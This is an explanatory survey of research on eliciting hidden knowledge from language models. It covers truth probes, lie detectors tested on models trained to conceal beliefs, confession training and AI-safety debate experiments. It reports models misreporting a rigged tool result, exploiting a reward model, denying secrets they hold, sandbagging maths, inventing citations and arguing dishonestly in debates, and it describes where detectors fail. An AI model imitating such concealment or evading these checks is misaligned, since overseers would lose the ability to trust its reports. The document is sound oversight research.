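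In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 called the tool but reported 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave the number. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy while answering and had not planned to mislead anyone. A separate method for tracing computations supported part of this account by showing that the model relied on an answer it had worked out before calling the tool.

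The descriptions also sometimes mention phrases or names that never appeared in the text, so they can be wrong about the model's beliefs too, where nobody can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and that true claims tended to recur from one word to the next.

They also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. This version exploited supposed flaws in the model that scored its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An automated investigator had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits. Anthropic reports that the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it had the descriptions but not the training data, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

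### How a probe learns to read truth

A probe takes less compute than the verbalizer and is easier to score, because it answers one fixed question instead of writing whatever helps to rebuild an activation. To train a probe, researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false, record the activations at one layer, and look for a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. The simplest method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Logistic regression instead adjusts the probe's weights step by step until the predicted probabilities fit the labels.

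Either way, the labels come from people. People's beliefs about easy statements match the truth, so a probe may learn to detect what people believe instead of what is true. The same problem arises with the direct translator and the human simulator, which fit the training labels equally well, though a probe is a much smaller model.

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way around labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes a question and attaches each of the two possible answers to it, which gives a pair of texts *x⁺* and *x⁻*. One of them must be true and the other false. The probe assigns each a probability *p* of being true, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

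[*p*(*x⁺*) − (1 − *p*(*x⁻*))]² + [min(*p*(*x⁺*), *p*(*x⁻*))]².

The first term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises indecision. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no". The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 is perfectly consistent, but its total is 0.25.

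A probe could bring the formula to zero just by detecting which text ends in "yes", so Burns and colleagues first subtract the average activation of the "yes" texts from each "yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "no" texts. The formula also doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood, because a probe that gets every answer backwards is just as consistent as one that gets every answer right. Someone has to supply a few known answers to decide which end of the scale means "true".

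Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). They showed that a probe for any yes-or-no property of a question can get a perfect score, whether or not the property has anything to do with truth. If *f* is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, the probe can set *p*(*x⁺*) = *f* and *p*(*x⁻*) = 1 − *f*. The first term is then [*f* − *f*]² = 0, and the second term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

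In practice, a linear probe can find only properties that the activations represent linearly, and it tends to find a prominent one. When Farquhar and colleagues added an irrelevant word, such as "banana" or "shed", to the end of film reviews, the probe could detect which word was there instead of whether the review was positive. For ELK, a more troubling property is "a person would say yes". A person's opinions can be perfectly consistent and confident but wrong, and CCS cannot penalize the errors.

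So a probe needs testing on cases where the truth and its plausible substitutes come apart, and the tester must know both.

### Models with planted knowledge

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, deliberately built such cases by training models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, when "Bob" appears, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The team trained 96 quirky models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks.

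They then trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output rather than the truth would repeat Bob's mistakes. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

To put the result on a scale, they set a floor with a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers and a ceiling with a probe trained on true answers in Alice's prompts:

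share of gap recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

On Bob's hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, supervised logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than the training ones. CCS recovered 54%, but only 15% when trained on all the questions together, as its inventors intended.

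Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth, but some on later layers instead matched what the model was about to output. Results also depended on how the questions were worded. On Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap with a single question format and none of it when the format varied.

The experiment shows that a model can still represent the right answer while it gives a wrong one. But these models may not have been misreporting anything, because several of the tasks ask what Bob thinks, such as whether he thinks a certain city is in the northern hemisphere. A model that has learned Bob's habits answers such a question accurately by repeating his mistake. The training also taught the right answers explicitly in Alice's prompts, which may have made them easier to find than knowledge a model has learned incidentally.

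Later experiments planted knowledge that the training data never stated. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. Neither the prompts nor the training data contained the word, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

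Later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) added two other kinds of model that keep a secret. One follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal what the instruction says. The other, based on Gemma 2 9B, answers questions about health or clothing as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man), but denies knowing the user's gender.

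The researchers checked that the models used their secrets. For example, they gave the gender model questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. The trained models scored far above the originals, and about as well as an original model that had the secret in its prompt. By this test, the models have and use information that they deny having.

A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret. In the most effective trick, which needed no access to activations, the researchers wrote the first words of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. With such tricks, the auditor guessed the encoded instructions and the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time. The Taboo word was harder to extract because training had strongly suppressed that English word, and asking for it in another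 language helped.

Tools that read the activations also improved the auditor's guesses, but less reliably. When someone asks outright for the secret, the model can refuse without using it, so the activations may contain little about it at that moment. But to answer a question about clothing, the model has to use its information about the user.

As a control, the researchers gave the auditor the same kind of readings from the original models. These generally did not help, so the signal came from the secret. An earlier draft had reported much better results for the activation tools, because training only on secret-related conversations had left traces of the secret throughout the Taboo and gender models' activations. The researchers corrected this by mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations. Anyone who plants knowledge to test a detector risks making it too easy to find.

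### Lie detectors on models with verified beliefs

The most thorough recent test of detectors comes from Cooney at the UK's AI Security Institute, who in June 2026 surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or conceal things. Cooney found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For instance, one version of Cywiński and colleagues' gender model was meant to believe that the user was female, but in new situations it still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

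To get firmer cases, Cooney trained 13 models of seven types, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B. One type invents academic citations on AI safety, and another underperforms on maths questions asked in English. In training, he kept only examples whose chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief while the final answer denied it. For example, the reasoning of a model trained to deny knowing the user's gender might include that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, followed by an answer that it has no such information.

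A model trained on such text might just recite it, so Cooney also tested whether the belief affected behaviour in new tasks. For example, he asked the gender models to translate a sentence into French, where the speaker's gender changes word endings. The models based on Qwen 3.6 assumed the trained gender in 78% of new cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 did so in 60%. Even a model that fully held the belief would not reach 100%, because many questions had acceptable answers that did not depend on gender.

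He compared four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the chain of thought and the answer and grades how likely it is that the model lied.
- The Apollo probe, named after the research group that developed it, learns from true and false facts under honest and deceptive instructions, and averages its score over the whole answer.
- The "Did You Lie" probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at its yes or no.
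- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie, and looks for a telltale pattern in the log-probabilities (or logprobs) of the two replies, a measure of how likely the model is to give each.

The first test used 31 models with public weights, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Cooney instructed or pressured them to give false answers to trivia questions that they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. This is encouraging for oversight, but the test covered only lies that a prompt had called for.

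On the 13 trained models, the two probes and the classifier did far worse. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
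| "Did You Lie" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The last column helps explain the collapse. AUROC measures only whether lies tend to score higher than honest answers, regardless of where the alarm is set. The Apollo probe still ranks lies above honest answers fairly well, but Cooney set its alarm to go off on 1% of ordinary answers, and at that setting it no longer separates the two. Some of the signal survives, but a user without known lies for adjusting the alarm would get little from it.

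Training seems to have hurt the "Did You Lie" probe. When Cooney put the gender secret in the original models' instructions instead of training it in, the probe still scored 0.85. The other two detectors scored close to chance in that test too, so they seem to struggle with this kind of lie whether it comes from training or instructions.

Only the judge still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an advantage, because it reads the chain of thought and Cooney had selected training examples whose chains of thought revealed the belief. If a model also left the belief out of its reasoning, as R1 did with helpful hints, the judge would have much less evidence.

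Other studies face the same difficulty, because showing that a model is lying requires first showing what it believes, which already requires some form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can expose in another way. Cooney also did not train any model to evade the detectors. He thinks detectors cannot yet support high-confidence claims about beliefs, but may still be useful alongside other tools in an audit, where a moderate signal can suggest where to look.

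### Training models to admit misreporting

Developers can try to reward a model for admitting misbehaviour, instead of detecting its lies from the outside. In late 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to add a "confession" after its answer, reporting whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. They scored the confession only for honesty and did not let it affect the answer's score, so a model that had cheated on a task could admit it without being penalised. In their tests, the model often admitted misbehaviour that its answer had left out.

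This removes one reason for silence, but whoever scores the confession must still be able to tell whether it is honest. In training, the scorer can do so for a broken instruction or a rigged test, because the evidence is in the transcript. If the scorer makes predictable mistakes, Friedl and colleagues' result about learnable mistakes applies to confessions as much as to answers, and the confession that scores best is the one the scorer expects.

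The honest second persona in *Split Personality Training* also gets admissions from the model itself. Unlike a verbalizer or a probe, it has direct access to the model's internal states and needs no separate decoder. Cooney suggests combining the approaches by training a model with reinforcement learning to confess when asked whether it lied, but he has not tried this. The training would also have to penalise false confessions, or a model could earn high reward by confessing to everything.

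## How a debate is supposed to bring out hidden knowledge

People who score answers or confessions can reward only the honesty they are able to recognise. Debate brings in a second model, which earns its reward by showing the judge what the first one left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game with five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
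3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as choosing the debater that made the most useful true statement. The game is mainly for training the models. After training, a user can read the answer a debater gives at the second step without running the rest of the game.

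In a zero-sum debate, either model could win by exposing a lie they had agreed on. If trainers instead tried to reward both debaters whenever both were honest, the two could agree on the same lie and both be rewarded, because trainers have no independent way to tell when debaters are honest.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments must settle whether this holds in a given setting. The main reason to expect it to hold is that a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while its opponent needs to find only one part that fails. Irving and colleagues therefore want a debater to lose if one flaw is exposed, even if its other points were persuasive.

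"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. The first debater says Alaska and the second says Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. The first debater then mentions that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters raise each fact because it could change the verdict. The judge may feel certain before hearing the decisive fact, so the exchange continues until one debater has nothing left that it expects to change the judge's mind. A debate can be short even when the full argument would be very long, because the debaters follow a single line of objections and replies instead of listing everything about both places.

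Debate also makes it harder for the human simulator to earn reward. "Bali" earns full reward if people score the answer straight away, but it loses a debate if the opponent knows of a passport problem that has no solution. The reward still depends on what the judge believes, so a hidden fact affects it only if a debater raises the fact and the judge accepts it.

### The vault with two advocates

Suppose the SmartVault's AI proposes a plan of several thousand commands that would let a thief take the diamond while the camera replays an old recording. The forecast footage shows the diamond on its pedestal. Two copies of one model, both with access to what the predictor has computed, debate the plan before the vault carries it out. One argues that the diamond will be safe and the other that it will be gone. The judge can watch the footage and look up any single command, but can't follow the whole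 plan.

The advocate for "safe" points to the footage. The advocate for "gone" could reply that a thief will take the diamond, but the judge has little reason to believe this, because that advocate would say so whether or not it was true. The advocate can make a stronger case by pointing out that command number 4,112 switches the camera from live video to a stored recording. The judge can check this by finding the command in the plan and looking it up in the camera's manual.

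This disclosure decides the debate because the footage was the only evidence that the diamond would be safe. Any excuse from the advocate for "safe" gives the judge something else to check. If it calls the switch a routine test, its opponent can point out that the next command unlocks the rear door and that the camera returns to live video only after the door has closed.

Both copies knew about command 4,112 from the start. The copy arguing for "gone" needed to reveal it to win, while its opponent had a strong reason to keep quiet about it. If the diamond were going to be safe, the advocate for "gone" could still invent a threat, but it would have to connect the threat to some command, and its opponent could explain what that command does.

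The example works because the plan contains evidence that neither debater can fake. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the judge never sees the coin. The judge would be in the same position here if the only evidence of the theft were the predictor's internal forecast, since one advocate would report a theft and the other would deny it.

Evidence can also influence a debate without anyone showing it. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If one player claims that a pixel is green and the other knows it isn't, the other can reveal it and win. A player who leaves the pixel hidden therefore concedes the claim. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games, but they did not run a formal experiment.

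### Narrowing a dispute to one number

A debate can also settle a question that would take the judge far too long to work through. Suppose the judge needs to know the sum of 1,024 numbers but has time only to add a few pairs and look up one entry. The true sum is 51,200, but one debater, the claimant, says it is 51,207.

The claimant must now give a subtotal for each half of the list. The judge checks that the two subtotals add up to 51,207. If they do, at least one of them is false, because two true subtotals would add up to 51,200. The other debater, the critic, picks a false one, and the claimant has to split that half the same way.

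| Halvings so far | Entries in dispute | Claimed sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 51,207 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 25,911 | 25,904 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | 12,836 | 12,829 |
| 9 | 699 to 700 | 98 | 91 |
| 10 | 700 | 45 | 38 |

After ten halvings, the claimant is committed to saying that entry 700 is 45. The judge looks it up, finds 38, and awards the debate to the critic. The judge did ten additions and one look-up, whereas adding the whole list takes 1,023 additions. The claimant could have spread the error over several entries, but at least one of the two subtotals would still have been false at each halving. If the claimant had given the true total and true subtotals, every sequence of halvings would have ended at a correct entry.

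Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. After about *n* halvings, the judge checks whether one number is prime. This saves the judge time but doesn't reduce the debaters' work. The critic has to know which half contains the false count, and the best method the paper cites for counting the primes takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps.

### The analogy with complexity theory

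Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

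Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, which reads a question *q* and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 to accept the claim or 0 to reject it.

| Who speaks | When the answer is "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the judge answers alone | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| One model, and the judge checks its argument | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP |
| A claimant, then a critic | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 | Σ₂P |
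| Both, for a polynomial number of turns | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The last formula means that the claimant has an opening statement such that, whatever the critic replies, the claimant has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. A judge who checks one model's argument directly can handle problems in NP. If two models debate and both play optimally, the same kind of judge can handle any problem in PSPACE, including who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves. An amateur could judge that debate by watching two perfect players and counting the score.

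The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation and always find the best statement, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also allows a different *H* for each problem, whereas real debates have to use the judges available. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, but take them as a sign that debate could, in principle, be limited by the models' ability rather than the judge's.

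A classical theorem shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted model, so the judge's power in the table doesn't depend on having an opponent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why debate is still useful. The theorem requires a task with an exact mathematical definition, and it fails if some steps depend on a black box, such as a person deciding whether a study is well designed. Two competing models can still help the verifier check such tasks.

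### Limiting the debaters' work

If the honest debater needs an exponential amount of computation, it may lose to a liar because it runs out of time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate so that the honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if the liar's is unlimited.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, describes the basic version. The claimant writes out every step of its reasoning, the critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If an honest solution takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs about *T* log *T* steps, and the number of human judgments stays constant regardless of *T*. The debaters also have to predict what people would say about many steps, but a person judges only the disputed one.

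The post compares the liar to Robert Moses, who drafted laws for New York State and slipped in a few phrases that gave him great personal power. The legislators who passed the laws did not notice. Reading every law closely enough to catch this would take a lot of work. An opponent with the same legal skill could point to the phrases, and the judge would have to interpret only those.

People often disagree about such judgments, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the answers vary from person to person. In their example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a methodological flaw. It predicts that three quarters of people would agree that the study has the flaw. If the critic objects, raters judge whether the study has the flaw, and the claimant wins if close to three quarters of them say it does.

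For this version, the number of human judgments grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in the individual judgments. If the probability behind every judgment shifted by 0.01, the probability of the final answer could shift by up to *K* × 0.01. The number of judgments is constant for a given *K*, but it can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol checks the claimed proportion to within 1/600, which takes millions of samples under its formula. A better proof might reduce that number, but the theorem doesn't show that a few raters would be enough.

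The guarantee also covers only reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data whose human-checkable version would be too long for it to write out. The debaters could try to break the shortcut into smaller and smaller questions, but this makes obfuscated arguments possible.

### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the question and the transcript a judge must read, a quantity they call debate query complexity. They show that any yes-or-no question that a circuit of *s* logic gates can answer needs at most

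log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. The claimant writes down the output of every gate and the critic names one that is wrong. Reading the name takes log₂(*s*) bits, and the judge then reads three more: the gate's claimed output and its two inputs.

The same method would shorten the debate about the 1,024 numbers. The claimant would write out all 1,023 additions at once. The critic would need only ten bits to identify the wrong one, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The judge would then read the three numbers in that addition.

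Their main theorem extends this to everything that debate can efficiently decide. For an input of *n* bits, the judge has to read a number of bits proportional to log *n*. They say that a million-bit input needs only about 20 queries, but that figure is log₂ of a million and leaves out the constants. A question that takes a circuit of a trillion gates would need up to 43 queries by their formula, which is still very few.

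A query here means reading one bit, whereas a person judging a disputed sentence in a contract may have to read several pages to understand it. The 2026 results also again assume that the debaters have unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the saving holds without that assumption, and whether debates between real language models produce a similar one.

### The 2018 experiment

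In 2018, language models could not yet hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time with six such pixels and 48.2% with four.

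One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could not alter, and the judge then decided which of the two digits fitted better. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The test was demanding in one respect, because the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of them won.

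These figures depend on making the liar name its digit in advance. When the liar could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit, the honest debater won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Committing to a digit prevents the liar from changing its answer to suit the pixels already shown.

Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. One suggested explanation is that debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit. The best way to show that a 5 is not an 8 is to reveal the blank space where the 8 would have another stroke. The honest debater could see that space, but the rules did not allow them to reveal it.

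The debaters were search programs rather than trained models, and they could try out thousands of possible moves on the judge before choosing one. The result therefore supports the claim that honesty has an advantage in this game when both sides play well, but it doesn't show that training would lead a model to play honestly. In later experiments, language models argue about a text that the judge cannot see.

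### Variants of the game

Taking turns can favour one side. In the six-pixel game, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Irving and colleagues suggest having both debaters make their statements at the same time, which removes the advantage but may make the game harder to learn. Each debate could also be run twice, once in each order, but this doubles the judge's reading.

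*Writeup* describes more structured rules, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in 2019 by having people debate physics puzzles. In their early free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions or changed the subject, and even capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer. Under the new rules, both debaters write a short argument at the same time, then object to parts of each other's argument and decide which objections to concede. The next round is about one of the objections still in dispute, and whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

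This let the dishonest debater use a vague word and decide later what it had meant. In one puzzle, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it includes the air, the total amount of water displaced doesn't increase. The debater could choose whichever meaning defended the step being challenged.

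Cross-examination prevents this by letting the critic question a copy of its opponent as it was when it made the argument. The copy doesn't know which step the critic will attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning would defend that step. If it answers consistently, the critic attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If different copies give different answers, the critic can show the judge the contradiction. People can only imitate this procedure, but a language model can be rerun from an earlier point in the transcript.

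In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution can be far too long for the judge to read, but the critic can ask separate copies of the other debater about individual parts. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, although they thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat it.

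Another variant, from the 2018 paper, lets each debater see the other's activations from earlier turns, which makes it closer to the methods that read a model's activations. Irving and colleagues expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, but not necessarily to refute, because the debater who finds a lie still has to convince a judge who can't read activations.

The rules also differ in who chooses the sides. In the original proposal, both debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, so neither has to lie. Experiments often assign the sides instead, so that one debater always argues for the wrong answer and researchers can test whether the debater with the right answer can win. In open debate, one debater chooses its side and the other has to argue against it. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, which picks its own answer, and it shows whether the model argues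 for the truth when it has a choice.

In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) gives a reason for assigning debaters their sides. Listeners can usually assume that a person who chooses to defend a claim believes it. Bowman would not assume that a language model picks the side its evidence best supports, and he compares the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

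### The conditions for disclosure

All of these versions need at least one debater that knows the relevant fact. Using two copies of the same model helps, because each copy can know what the other is hiding. If neither knows the answer, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater that admits this and successfully argues that the debate cannot settle the question. A debater that knows only that its opponent has made an error somewhere may not know enough. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) says that obfuscated arguments left the early promise of debate in doubt.

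The debater must also be able to state the fact in terms the judge can use, though the judge doesn't always need to understand every word. In a dispute over a long mathematical proof, a judge who doesn't know what a "left adjoint" is could still see that a conclusion about one follows from premises both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this kind of judgment.

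Then the debater has to support its claims with evidence the judge can check. Bowman suggests that this might be a scientific paper or code the judge can run, depending on the task. He also acknowledges that his approach fails if even the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge.

Finally, the debater must get a higher reward for revealing the fact than for withholding it. In Bowman's design, the reward depends on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% sure of an answer, the debater arguing for it gains a little and the opponent loses a little. A judge who finds neither case convincing can stay at 50%, which gives both debaters a reason to offer better evidence.

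Barnes and colleagues tell their judges to assume that at least one debater is honest, and so to accept anything the two agree on. If both debaters withhold the same fact, the judge will therefore miss it. The zero-sum reward is supposed to give one of them a reason to reveal the fact, but it can do so only if the fact would change the verdict. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a judge who ignores the evidence gives a debater no reason to reveal it. Judges do sometimes change their minds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58% on questions about scientific and technological discoveries.

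## Experiments in which the debaters see a text the judge cannot

In later experiments, as in the 2018 digit game, the judge sees only what the debaters reveal, but a story replaces the image. The debaters read the story, and the judge has to answer a question about it. This imitates latent knowledge because the debaters have information that settles the question but that the judge cannot observe. The researchers also have the story, so they know the right answer and can count how often the judge finds it, which they could not do if the information existed only inside a model.

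### Stories, questions and quotations

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Researchers keep the right answer and one tempting wrong answer to each question, and assign each debater one to defend. They favour hard questions, which careful readers got right but most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story. General knowledge helps little because the stories are fiction.

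*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about an alien ship with human passengers. The question is what the ship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one adds that the masters are bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argues that bounty hunters would want them unharmed. The reply quotes the ship's explanation that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

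A judge who trusts neither debater can still rely on that line if someone has checked that it comes from the story. In later experiments, software checks the quotations and marks exact matches as verified. Without such a check, the debater arguing for the bounty hunters could invent a scene with them in it, and the judge would have no way to find out.

A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the story. For example, the remark about displeased masters fits both answers until the judge sees the other line. Quotations also can't directly prove that something is absent. To conclude that the story never mentions bounty hunters, the judge has to reason that the opponent would have quoted any passage that did.

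### Short debates with limited access to the story

The earliest of these studies limited the judges' time with the story instead of hiding it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds per question. The workers alternated between three versions of the task. The first provided only the story, the second added short extracts that writers had chosen to support each answer, and the third also added a written argument for each side. Three workers judged each question in each version.

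The workers were most accurate with the extracts and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of them said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need more than one turn, since the writers had not responded to each other.

Their follow-up added a counter-argument to each argument. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, 72.8% with the arguments as well, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. Encouraging judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure didn't give the arguments an advantage either.

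These experiments are weak tests of whether debate reveals hidden information, because the judges could look at the story themselves and the extracts pointed them to the relevant passages. The writers also never had to defend their claims in a live exchange.

### Debates between people

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judge. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

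The scoring rewarded judges for being confident in the right answer and for finishing quickly:

judge's score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gives the right answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who reaches 80% after continuing twice scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42, while one who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Each debater scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave to their answer. These two scores do not add up to a constant, so the game was not strictly zero-sum, but anything that raised one debater's score lowered the other's.

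For comparison, judges also questioned a single consultant, who defended the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the rest. Human experts argued in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and GPT-4 argued in another 87 debates and 76 consultancies. People judged all 413 sessions.

With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story, 3.5% compared with 5.8%. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have been right only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

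The judges' mistakes help explain the gap. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. A debater on the other side would have had a reason to quote it. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer left out important evidence. Each percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes.

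With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were no more accurate in debates (78%) than in consultancies (80%). GPT-4 debated poorly, and 35% of the material it quoted had already appeared earlier in the debate. It was also less convincing than humans when defending a wrong answer as a consultant. It fooled the judge 13% of the time, while human consultants did so 40% of the time. Judges did worse when GPT-4 defended the right answer than when it defended a wrong one, perhaps because a clumsy lie reveals the right answer while an honest consultant leaves the judge in doubt.

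Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that debate improves with more skilled experts while consultancy gets worse. But people and GPT-4 differ in more than skill. The team also began collecting consultancies only in June 2023, four months after the first debates, so the mix of participants differed between the two. Partial checks supported the main result, but its significance level was 0.04, so even a small bias from such differences could make it non-significant.

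### Debates between language models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear gain from debate with language models as the debaters. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo was used for both the debaters and the consultant. Debate and consultancy sessions each had three rounds and at most 900 words, so that debate would not do better simply because the judge had more to read. The judges were language models and 21 people, who made 953 judgments in the final test.

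| Experts | Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

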